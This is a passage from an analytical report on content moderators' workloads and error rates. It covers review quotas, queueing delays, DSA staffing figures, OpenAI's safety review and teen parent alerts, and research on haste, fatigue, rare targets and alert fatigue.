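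Chatterjee saw that moderators tended to give priority to items they could assess quickly, which left the more complex cases waiting. That is a sensible response to a target based on the number of items reviewed. In a batch of 100, for example, 90 items might take 10 seconds each and the other ten might take five minutes each. A moderator with half an hour could finish all the easy items and three of the hard ones. She would have reviewed 93 items, but seven of the ten cases that most needed a person would still be waiting. If she started with the hard cases, she would finish only six items in the same half hour.

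The software's design also affected decisions. On some platforms, removing a problematic post took two steps, while making it less visible took four, and Chatterjee found that moderators were more likely to remove such posts altogether. If a step takes two seconds, the milder option takes four seconds longer, or about a fifth of the time available for the item. Choosing it every time would add 100 minutes to a shift. A platform may believe that its moderators are choosing removal on the merits when many are choosing it because it takes fewer steps. Chatterjee recommends simple design changes and a rethink of the targets, and this particular problem looks easy to fix.

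The figure of 1,500 comes from interviews with moderators rather than from platforms' logs, and it applies to outsourced work in India. Teams elsewhere, particularly specialist ones, may have more time. Chatterjee also found that the moderators had low pay and limited training, and that many were new graduates who were unlikely to complain in a difficult job market, so there was little pressure from them to lower the targets.

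An employer might set a target like this to need fewer reviewers. The invented chatbot company has 50,895 flags a day. At a minute per chat, reading them would take 106 people working eight hours without a break. At 1,500 items per shift, 34 people could do it. On paper, the company would save two-thirds of the wages, and every flag would still get a human decision.

### What a headcount leaves out

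The DSA requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to publish at least every six months the number of people they assign to moderating content for EU users, broken down by official EU language. They must also describe these people's qualifications, training and support. Dividing the number of decisions in such a report by the number of moderators does not necessarily give a moderator's workload.

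In an invented example of what can go wrong, a platform reports 60 moderators who work in Finnish and 300,000 removals of Finnish posts over six months. That is 5,000 removals per moderator, or 40 per working day, which seems to leave a comfortable 12 minutes for each.

But suppose software made 80% of the removals, so the moderators made only 60,000, and that they removed one in ten of the posts they looked at. They then looked at 600,000 posts. The posts they left up also took time to review, though they don't count as removals. Suppose too that the 60 people together do only as much Finnish work as 20 full-time moderators would, because many of them also work in Swedish or English. Each full-time equivalent then handles 240 posts a day, with two minutes for each. The published figures are the same as before, but the time per post is a sixth of the first estimate.

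The estimate could also be too high or too low for other reasons. A moderator may spend part of the week on appeals or advertisements. Some posts are pictures with no words, so a moderator can review them without knowing the poster's language. Headcounts for English are especially hard to interpret because a platform may use the same people to review posts from outside the EU.

A very low headcount still means that there are hours when no reviewer is working. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays. A platform with two moderators for a language cannot have one at work all the time.

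Random arrivals also cause longer delays in small teams. In the queueing model above, a single team with a capacity of 100 items an hour and 90 arrivals has an average delay of six minutes. If the company divides the same reviewers and work equally among ten language teams, each has a capacity of ten items an hour and nine arrivals, and the average delay becomes an hour. The delay grows because a Bulgarian speaker with nothing to do can't help with a rush in Danish. A platform that appears to have enough reviewers overall could therefore still be slow in many of its languages.

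### OpenAI's reviewers

There is even less public information about staffing at AI companies. In 2025, OpenAI said that it sends conversations in which users plan to harm others to "a small team" with the authority to ban accounts, but it did not say how many people are on the team. The Pulitzer Center story about reviewers who cannot keep up describes their task as trawling through millions of ChatGPT messages.

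Even a million messages is a lot for a small team. At ten seconds each, reading them would take nearly 2,800 hours, roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Ten seconds might be enough for a single message, but a reviewer who has to understand the person writing would also need to read the conversation around it.

Many more people than this read ChatGPT conversations, but most of them seem to have a different job. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked internal documents and real prompts to describe people who read users' chats to improve OpenAI's models. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, put their number in the hundreds. These contractors produce training material and are separate from the team that handles safety flags, so counting them as safety reviewers would make OpenAI's capacity to respond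 to danger look far larger than it is.

OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says the company aims to review reports from users and others "as quickly as possible". A company can meet that aim with a queue of any length, because how quickly it can review reports depends on how many reviewers it has hired.

#### Alerts to parents

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. They can't read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI says it may notify them in rare cases where its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The notification goes out by email, text message, push notification or all three, and contains only what a parent needs to support the teenager's safety.

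In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the family media charity Common Sense Media, published a test of these alerts. Its researchers tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that no alert arrived when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. The alert system went off twice across 450 of the safety prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

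OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. It also said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, was unpersuaded. He told NPR that his team recommends teenagers not use the product for now (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

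The system may catch more than 1% of teenagers in danger even though it sent only two alerts for 450 prompts, because several prompts can belong to one conversation, which needs only one alert, and some prompts may not have called for one. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is stronger evidence that the system often fails to alert parents. If OpenAI's system alerted parents in one out of four such cases, and each account had an independent chance, there would be only about a 3% chance of no alerts from a dozen accounts. However, the accounts were probably not independent, because a single fault in linking them could have blocked every alert. The calculation also assumes that testers behaved like real teenagers in distress, and OpenAI seems to object to that kind of assumption.

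The test does not show whether overworked reviewers were to blame, because the testers could see only that no alert arrived. Before an alert reaches a parent, software has to flag the conversation, a reviewer has to agree that it is serious, and the message has to go to the right person. The software may have flagged nothing, reviewers may have looked at the conversations and dismissed them, or the flags may have sat in a queue. OpenAI could find out which happened by tracing the test accounts through its records.

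Teenagers say many dark things they don't mean, so a sensitive alert system would have the same trouble with false alarms as the invented classifier. A false alarm could expose something private to a parent and discourage the teenager from talking to anyone, which justifies having a person check each alert before it goes out. But the alert then has to wait until that person gets to the case, and a parent who hears nothing can't tell whether nothing was flagged or a case is still waiting for review.

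#### Referrals to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

We can infer almost nothing about workload from the total because OpenAI has not published the number of conversations behind it. If reviewers spent 20 minutes on each of 2,000 cases to find 200 worth referring, the reading took 667 hours, a little more than one full-time reviewer can do in a quarter. If they read 200,000 cases at the same pace, it took nearly 67,000 hours, or about 128 full-time reviewers for the quarter. What OpenAI published is consistent with both, and also with software flagging 200,000 cases and reviewers having time for a tenth of them.

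OpenAI says the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and it linked to two news reports in support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. The authorities alleged that for two months the farmer had written to ChatGPT about planning to murder his son, aged eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

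If the referral led to his arrest, it probably isn't one of the 200, because counting back 54 days from 13 August puts the start of his detention around 20 June, before the third quarter began. The case shows that a referral can reach police in another country in time for them to act, but not how often that happens or how many equally worrying conversations nobody had read yet.

OpenAI publishes totals for some of its other safety work. For the first half of 2026, its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material, or about 700 a day. This total doesn't measure human review, because software can recognise copies of known images without anyone looking at them, but outsiders can use it to compare one half-year with the next.

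OpenAI's promised safety report will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. According to Rijo, OpenAI says the report will include "relevant data" but has not listed the measures it will publish. The number of referrals alone would still not let readers judge whether the team is keeping up. They would need to know how many conversations the software flagged, how many of those a person read, and how long the slowest tenth waited for review.

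## Do reviewers make more mistakes when they have more to review?

A reviewer with twice as many items will usually make more mistakes in total, even if the error rate stays the same. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer makes about 38 mistakes in 750 items and 75 in 1,500. It is harder to tell whether the error rate itself rises with the number of items.

Reviewers' error rate could rise for several reasons, which people who write about overworked moderators often fail to distinguish. If the load doubles and the shift stays at eight hours, a reviewer has half as long for each item. If her employer lengthens the shift instead, she has the same time per item but may be tired by the end. And if her job depends on a daily count, she has a reason to pick the quickest answer even when she has time to find a better one. These problems need different remedies. More breaks will not help a reviewer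 who has too few seconds per item, and more time per item may help little if her job still depends on the count.

There is good evidence that people make more errors when they have less time for a decision, though most of it comes from work other than content review. The evidence on tiredness is mixed.

### Stopping too early

Psychologists call the link between haste and error the speed-accuracy trade-off. A common explanation is that people gradually gather evidence for one answer or the other as they look, and some of it is misleading. The misleading evidence tends to cancel out if they keep looking. Someone who stops early is more likely to stop while it outweighs the rest, and so choose the wrong answer.

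A simple version of the mathematics shows which items suffer most. Suppose a reviewer must choose between removing and keeping a post, both answers are equally likely beforehand, and she picks whichever the evidence favours when her time runs out. Useful evidence grows in proportion to the time *t*, but the random noise grows only in proportion to its square root. The chance of a correct decision is then

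probability correct = Φ(k × √t)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the strength of the evidence into a probability, and *k* is how clear the item is. The table uses invented values of *k*, 1 for obvious spam and 0.25 for an ambiguous comment.

| Seconds spent | Obvious spam | Ambiguous comment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 84.1% |
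| 64 | over 99.9% | 97.7% |

Cutting the review time from 16 seconds to eight barely changes accuracy on the spam, but it lowers accuracy on the ambiguous comment by eight percentage points. A reviewer needs 64 seconds to judge the comment as accurately as the spam in four, because an item that is a quarter as clear takes 16 times as long.

Even this estimate is too optimistic about posts that depend on context, because the model assumes that every second of review is equally useful. A comment saying "you're dead tomorrow" looks like a threat until the reader scrolls up and finds two friends arranging a football match. A reviewer who stops after the first few seconds has seen only misleading evidence, so they will be wrong and probably quite confident.

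### What moderators report

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varied how much time working moderators had, or how many items they reviewed, and counted their mistakes. Mahlow concludes more generally that researchers do not yet understand well enough what makes joint decisions by people and software good or bad.

Most of the direct evidence comes from interviews. *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025), the source of the figure of 19 seconds per item, is based on interviews with 16 moderators in India. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), by the same researchers, gives examples. One audio moderator skipped items flagged for reduced visibility because they took too long, so impersonations often stayed on the platform until another moderator intervened. Another was told to remove every word the software highlighted on a profile, and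 the researchers watched her delete words without checking the context. Over time, moderators also reduced long guidelines to a short list of clear violations that they could remember.

These shortcuts cause errors in both directions. According to the University of Queensland, harmful posts stay up and innocent ones come down.

Other sources describe similar working conditions. Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, a researcher's account of 38 interviews in India with moderators, contractors, trade unions and others, describes targets for both quality and quantity, and decisions that often have to be made within a few seconds. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021) list high accuracy and throughput targets among the most pressing concerns in moderators' open letters. *Impact of moderate severity content on moderator well-being*, from the outsourcing company TaskUs, acknowledges that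 moderators worry about rushing items that need interpretation, and that the pace can lower their accuracy scores. None of these sources reports error rates at different workloads.

An accuracy target may not protect against careless work. Chatterjee and her colleagues give the usual requirement as at least 95%. The Psychologist's *Invisible workers, hidden dangers* explains that this means agreeing with a manager or another quality assessor 95% of the time. If the assessor is also in a hurry, or reads the same short list of rules in the same way, the reviewer and assessor can agree on a wrong answer.

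Average accuracy also hides how well reviewers handle hard cases. Suppose a moderator reviews 1,500 items and gets all 1,200 easy ones right. She can get 75 of the 300 hard ones wrong, a quarter of the items that most needed a person, and still score 95%. A company that wanted to know whether haste was hurting judgement would have to score the hard items separately.

Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues (2024) checked a platform's decisions more independently in *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany*. They had legal coders reassess posts from an anonymous, medium-sized German platform that receives about 24,000 posts a day. In a random sample of 800 posts, the coders considered seven illegal. Because they often needed context, assessing each of these seven took them between just over one minute and 43 minutes. The platform had identified none of the seven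 as illegal, although it had removed two on other grounds.

The researchers did not measure how long the platform's own moderators took, so the study cannot show that haste caused these mistakes. Some of them seem to have a different cause. In a second sample, of 800 deleted posts, the coders could justify only 166 deletions under the law or the platform's terms. The other deleted posts included advice on which black shoes to buy. Even a moderator in a hurry could see that this advice is harmless, so those moderators may have been following unwritten rules, or hardly any rules at all. The coders' own judgements are also open to dispute, since they mostly disagreed about why the seven posts were illegal.

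### Less time for each decision

The best evidence on what happens when an employer cuts the time for a decision comes from the US Patent Office. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications* (2017), studied more than a million applications that the office dealt with between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spend an average of only 19 hours on each application, including reading it, searching for earlier inventions, writing to the applicant and dealing with the reply. The office expects examiners to work faster as they are promoted, and each step up in pay grade cuts their allotted time by about 10% to 15%.

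Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through these promotions, so differences between careful and careless people don't affect the comparison. But promoted examiners had also become more experienced and better paid. The researchers could partly separate the effects of experience and pay from that of allotted time because examiners were promoted after different numbers of years, and some promotions and pay rises left the allotted time unchanged. Supervisors also generally assigned applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners were not simply getting the stronger ones.

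As patent examiners' allotted time fell by roughly half between the lowest and highest grades studied, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to combine several sources to show that the invention was an obvious step.

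A higher grant rate does not prove that the extra patents were mistakes, so Frakes and Wasserman checked what happened when the same inventors applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar criteria but spend more on each application. After promotions left US examiners with less time, the inventors of newly granted US patents were less likely to succeed in Europe and Japan. This suggests that many of the extra patents were weak.

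Patent examiners and moderators both apply written rules to one case after another, and someone else sets how long they have. The Patent Office enforces these times through quotas that it checks every two weeks. But examiners get 19 hours per case and moderators get 19 seconds. With half the time, an examiner might run one fewer search, but a moderator might not see the end of the video. We can therefore infer little about moderation from the size of the effect among patent examiners.

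The kind of mistake reviewers make when short of time depends on which decision is easiest. An examiner who cannot give a reason for rejecting an application must grant it, so a shortage of time favours granting. If a platform's moderators have to justify removals but can leave a post up with one click, haste will probably leave more harmful posts online. The moderator who deleted highlighted words had the opposite incentive, so two platforms could put their reviewers under equal pressure and get opposite mistakes.

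Experiments on news headlines allow an amount of time much closer to what moderators get. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked 760 Americans to judge whether 32 political headlines were true. The half with no time limit got 72.7% right, while the half with six seconds per headline got 69.6% right, making about 11% more errors. The limit was fairly mild, since people in a pilot study with no time limit typically took about seven seconds.

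Time pressure made these participants worse at telling true from false, but it did not make them more inclined towards either answer. A likely reason for the contrast with patents is that both answers took the same effort, so nobody could save time by favouring one.

Limiting reading time can worsen people's judgement even if they have unlimited time to think afterwards. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026), in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, sent headlines to the phones of 110 people over two weeks. Some were genuine news, and a language model had inserted false information into others. On randomly chosen occasions, participants had only seven seconds to read the item. The limit barely changed their accuracy ratings for true news but raised those for false news, and the gap between the two shrank by about a quarter.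 This fits the idea that a judgement depends on the evidence people have taken in.

Participants in both experiments were members of the public who had no guidelines to apply and no recent practice with similar cases. Practice might help moderators cope with short time limits, at least on familiar kinds of posts. But short limits might also affect moderators more, because they may have to follow a long argument in the comments rather than judge a short, self-contained headline.

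A time limit causes errors only when it is shorter than the task needs. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, people matched faces less accurately with a target of one second than with two or four seconds, and one second was the only target they struggled to meet. A target that is harmless for spam may therefore be much too short for threats or medical claims.

### Busy shifts and long shifts

Radiologists, like moderators, work through mostly unremarkable items and must spot the few that matter. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, examined 643 errors made between 2014 and 2020 by specialists reading brain and spine scans at an American medical centre. On shifts with 19 scans or fewer, the specialists' colleagues later found 1.34 errors per 1,000 scans. On shifts with 67 to 90 scans, they found 3.03, or 2.26 times as many.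 The rate was lower on shifts with 91 or more scans, but there were few of those.

The difference is substantial, although known errors were rare even on the busy shifts. It is also a correlation, and the researchers did not adjust for other differences between shifts, such as their length. They chose the dividing lines that separated the error rates most clearly, which tends to exaggerate the contrast. But busy shifts might have included more simple scans, in which case the effect of volume on equally difficult scans would be larger than it looks.

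Since a busy shift may be both hurried and tiring, we can't tell from the figures whether haste or fatigue causes the mistakes. The figures also come from doctors with years of specialist training, who know much better what a correct answer looks like than a new moderator applying a recently changed guideline.

A much larger study, *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, covers 2.9 million examinations by radiologists who read scans remotely. Shifts averaged 68 examinations, but shifts with a major error averaged 119. A shift with twice as many examinations is nearly twice as likely to contain an error even if the radiologist is just as careful, so this difference alone doesn't show that heavier workloads make radiologists less accurate.

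The published figures allow a rough check. The number of examinations per shift had a standard deviation of 60.24 around a mean of 67.6. If every examination carried the same small risk of error, the average volume of shifts containing an error would be about

67.6 + (60.24² ÷ 67.6) ≈ 121

The observed figure was 119, so the difference in volume is almost exactly what we would expect if busy radiologists were no more error-prone than the rest. Ivanovic and colleagues avoid this problem by counting errors per 1,000 scans. A platform that found most of its wrong decisions on its busiest days would also need to compare error rates before blaming the workload.

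The larger study also found that errors peaked between 10 and 12 hours into a shift. That looks more like fatigue, although the hourly error count depends partly on how many scans radiologists read each hour. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025), by contrast, reports written at night needed correction no more often than those written during the day. The night staff had about 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 during the day, and the hospital required 24 hours of rest before a night shift and 48 hours afterwards. The lighter load and enforced rest may have made up for the late hours, but the study can't show which mattered more.

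#### Does accuracy fall during a shift?

People have worried about long stretches of watching since the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Many laboratory experiments have since found the same decline. But Taylor Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues did not find it in a very large study of real work, *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*.

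One study analysed the decisions of 360 experts who read breast X-rays from more than a million women in England. An expert typically spent 36 seconds on each woman's images, which is closer to a moderator's pace than almost any other skilled medical work is. Over 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the share of cancers that the experts found did not change significantly. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their average time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55.

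The order of the cases does not explain this. In one part of the study, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went on. The pattern also held when the researchers compared only sessions of similar length, so it did not arise simply because quick, confident experts chose to work for longer.

These experts controlled their own speed and breaks. They could stop when they felt tired or spend five minutes on a puzzling image, but a moderator with a quota may not be able to do either. Cancer is also rare among the women screened, and an expert who gradually grows more reluctant to call images suspicious may miss more in a setting where a different share of cases are positive. An earlier Norwegian study did find a small fall, of about 5%, in the number of cancers detected over the first 100 cases.

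*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that the quality of online crowd workers' output stayed consistent over time. Control over the work may also explain this result, since crowd workers do small paid tasks and can stop or switch tasks whenever they are tired or bored. An employer who cites the result to justify a long shift should give moderators the same freedom.

#### The parole judges

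A well-known study of decision fatigue is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. They examined 1,112 parole rulings by eight judges in Israel, whose days were divided into three sessions by two food breaks. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour in about 65% of cases at the start of a session and in almost none by the end. After a break, the rate returned to about 65%. Many people concluded that tired or hungry judges fall back on the easy answer, which is to refuse.

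That conclusion depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* (2011), reported that the two were related. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who were much less likely to get parole, usually came last. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

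Andreas Glöckner identified another problem with the study in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (2016). Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long when a break is near, the last cases before the break will be mostly short ones, and so mostly refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this could produce a good part of the decline in favourable rulings without any change in how the judges decided. The original study is therefore weak evidence for mental fatigue, and should not be used to predict how quickly a moderator's judgement will deteriorate.

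Anyone who studies moderators' logs faces the same problem. Chatterjee saw moderators put off complex items. If they leave these until the last hour, more of that hour's decisions will be overturned even if nobody is tired. To measure fatigue properly, a platform would have to assign items at random through the shift, or insert test items of known difficulty at different times. Neither would be hard, because the platform already controls the queue.

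### Disturbing material

Moderators may also make worse decisions because of what they see. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) cites decades of workers' complaints, press reports, lawsuits and interview studies suggesting that reviewing large amounts of harmful material under pressure can cause serious, possibly irreversible psychological harm.

Researchers have started to measure the harm to moderators more systematically. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) assessed the severity of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder among 166 moderators at an international contractor, and examined workload as one possible influence. Cook (2022), in *Awe Versus Aww*, had more than 300 experienced moderators judge 200 invented posts to test whether positive emotional stimulation relieved their stress. The benefit was small at best, and those who had moderated for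 longer had a stronger negative experience. The second finding compares different people, so it can't show that the extra years caused the distress, and it may understate the harm if the worst-affected moderators tend to leave.

These studies measure how moderators feel, so the effect on their decisions is mostly inferred, though the inference is reasonable. A moderator who dreads violent videos may turn off the sound, look away or remove the video at the first sign of blood. This leads to the right decision for most gore, but the wrong one for footage that documents a war crime if the platform allows such footage.

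Sickness among moderators also affects their colleagues. In the queueing model with a capacity of 100 items an hour and 90 arrivals an hour, losing 5% of the staff for a day doubles the average delay from six minutes to 12. The remaining moderators can keep the delay down only by spending less time on each item.

Higher turnover raises the share of beginners on a team. If every moderator takes three months to become competent and stays for exactly one year, a quarter of the team is still learning at any time, compared with an eighth if they stay for two years. These numbers are invented, and a real estimate would require measuring how much accuracy improves in the first months.

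Protecting moderators can slow their work. *HateBuffer* (2025) describes an experiment with a tool that rewrites hateful comments in less offensive words before a reviewer reads them. The rewriting did not reduce accuracy, but participants took longer to finish and were no less tired. Some may still have preferred the tool, since it seemed from interviews to support their well-being. If a company introduced such a tool without lowering its targets, the added time pressure would offset some of the protection.

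Moderators do not always want to see less of the most graphic material. TaskUs reports that most moderators who already have well-being support feel more overwhelmed by abrupt changes and awkward procedures than by graphic content. The company has an interest in saying so, but *HateBuffer* also cites observations that commercial moderators often prefer a few severe cases to many mildly offensive ones, which take more thought.

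Better support could help moderators stay long enough to become good at the job. But the Patent Office gives its most experienced examiners the least time, and Frakes and Wasserman note that their results challenge the common belief that keeping examiners longer is vital to better patents. A platform could likewise lose much of the benefit of keeping moderators for years if it raises their targets each time they improve.

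## What do false alarms and machine suggestions do to a reviewer's attention?

Even with plenty of time and a short shift, a reviewer can make more mistakes in one queue than in another, because her judgement also depends on what the queue contains. If she has just dismissed 50 flags in a row, she will probably expect the next one to be a false alarm too. If her screen shows the software's suggestion with a confidence score of 94%, she may stop looking for reasons to disagree.

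### Missing what rarely appears

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate two influences on a person's mistakes. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a reviewer can tell violations from harmless items. Her criterion is how much evidence she needs before she judges an item a violation.

In the simplest version of signal detection theory, every item gives the reviewer an impression of how bad it is. These impressions average 0 for harmless items and d′ for violations, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. She calls an item a violation when her impression of it is above her threshold. Raising the threshold gives her fewer false alarms and more misses, but makes her no better at telling violations from harmless items.

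The bar that produces the fewest mistakes depends on how common violations are. If *p* is the share of items that are violations and ln is the natural logarithm,

bar = d′ ÷ 2 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d′

The table applies this to an invented reviewer with a d′ of 3.

| Share of items that are violations | Best bar | Violations missed | Harmless items wrongly called violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 7% | 7% |
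| 10% | 2.23 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.03 | 51% | 0.12% |

The reviewer is equally perceptive in all three rows. Suppose she gets 10,000 items, 100 of them violations. With the bar at 1.5, she would miss about 7 violations and wrongly remove about 660 harmless items. With the bar at 3.03, she would wrongly remove only about 12 harmless items but miss 51 violations. The higher bar leads to far fewer mistakes in total, but it would be a disaster if the violations were death threats. If the company thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best bar is 1.5. But a reviewer may raise her bar because she keeps seeing harmless items, without anyone deciding that the higher bar is right.

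In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured how often people miss rare targets, using images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe's group suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" give up each search sooner.

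In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff replied that many of these people had seen the target but answered too fast. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Participants pressed one key if they saw a tool and another if they did not. Half also had a key that reversed their previous answer.

| Images containing a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, before using the key | Missed, after using the key |
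|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Participants who had the correction key used it almost entirely to correct misses. Those without it slowed down after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them they were wrong, which also suggests that they sometimes noticed their mistakes. With only ten people in each group, the experiment can't rule out that rarity still has some effect when people can correct themselves. But a button that reopens the last item would be easy to add to any moderation tool.

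The button is unlikely to be enough, because Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that in harder searches the effect persists even when people can correct or must confirm their answers. Participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment also took less than three seconds per image on average, so hasty key presses were a larger part of the problem than they would be for someone reading a long conversation.

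Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found that specialists also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, who missed 30% of the cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory.

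The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting for the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, not more. Some other medical studies have found no effect of prevalence. One of them, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, found none even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

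Boredom may explain much of why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. A quarter of the searches ended with a question about whether they had just been thinking about the task or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The researchers did not control when people's minds wandered, so the study does not establish that mind wandering caused the misses. If it did, giving reviewers more varied work will help more than telling them to be more suspicious.

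#### Is a moderation queue like a baggage scanner?

Violations are usually much more common in a filtered moderation queue than cancers are in breast screening. On the hypothetical platform in the first section, 20% of flagged posts were violations, but the chatbot company's figure of 1.8% was closer to the rate in the experiments.

But one kind of violation can be very rare even in a queue full of others. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches in a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A moderator who removes insults and spam all day may therefore be prone to miss the one post in a thousand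 that announces an attack in coded language.

The software also leaves reviewers with harmless items that look like violations. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that a classifier scored as most hateful. On average, 38% of these were offensive but not hateful, meaning they contained swearing or aggression but didn't attack a protected group. Filtering therefore raises the prevalence of violations, which should reduce misses, but it also makes the remaining items harder to tell apart.

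Reviewers can also become stricter when violations are rare. In a 2018 study by David Levari and colleagues, people who judged a series of requests began to call innocuous ones unethical as clearly unethical ones became rare. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. A moderator who sees serious abuse less often might likewise start removing mild rudeness. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Patrick Cox, 2026) compares the two effects and examines how feedback influences them. Reviewers could become too lenient or too strict, so a platform has to measure both kinds of mistake.

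### When most warnings are false

Hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and overdue tests, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. Hospitals commonly blame alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings when there are many and most prove unimportant. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review that found doctors override between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

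Ancker and colleagues wanted to know what kind of fatigue this was. Doctors might have too much information to sort the useful alerts from the useless ones, in which case the hospital should send fewer useless alerts. Or they might gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times, in which case changing its appearance might help.

One study analysed more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 doctors and nurse practitioners received at clinics in and around New York. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received the same alert about the same patient that year.

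Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower rate. These percentages are relative, so a rate 30% lower than 20% is 14%. The number of patients and visits per year made no detectable difference. Clinicians also did not generally respond less to six new reminders as the months passed, which counts against the idea that they had simply stopped noticing them.

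This is fairly good evidence that useless alerts do more harm than a high number of visits per year, but it does not show that time pressure is harmless, because a clinician with twice as many visits may work twice as many days. The researchers had no data on how rushed each visit was, and they compared clinicians with one another instead of changing anyone's alerts. They also cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so people may still get used to some kinds of alert.

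For moderation, the finding about repeats seems the most useful. If 40 users report the same post, a platform can show the reviewer one case with 40 reports instead of 40 cases. The software that flagged the Pakistani politician's video 45 times could also have shown a reviewer what had changed, if anything, since the last decision. The comparison with hospitals is loose, because an alert interrupts a doctor who is doing something else, while checking flags is a moderator's whole job. A moderator has to respond to every flag, though she can dismiss one after only a glance.

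#### Ignoring a warning can be sensible

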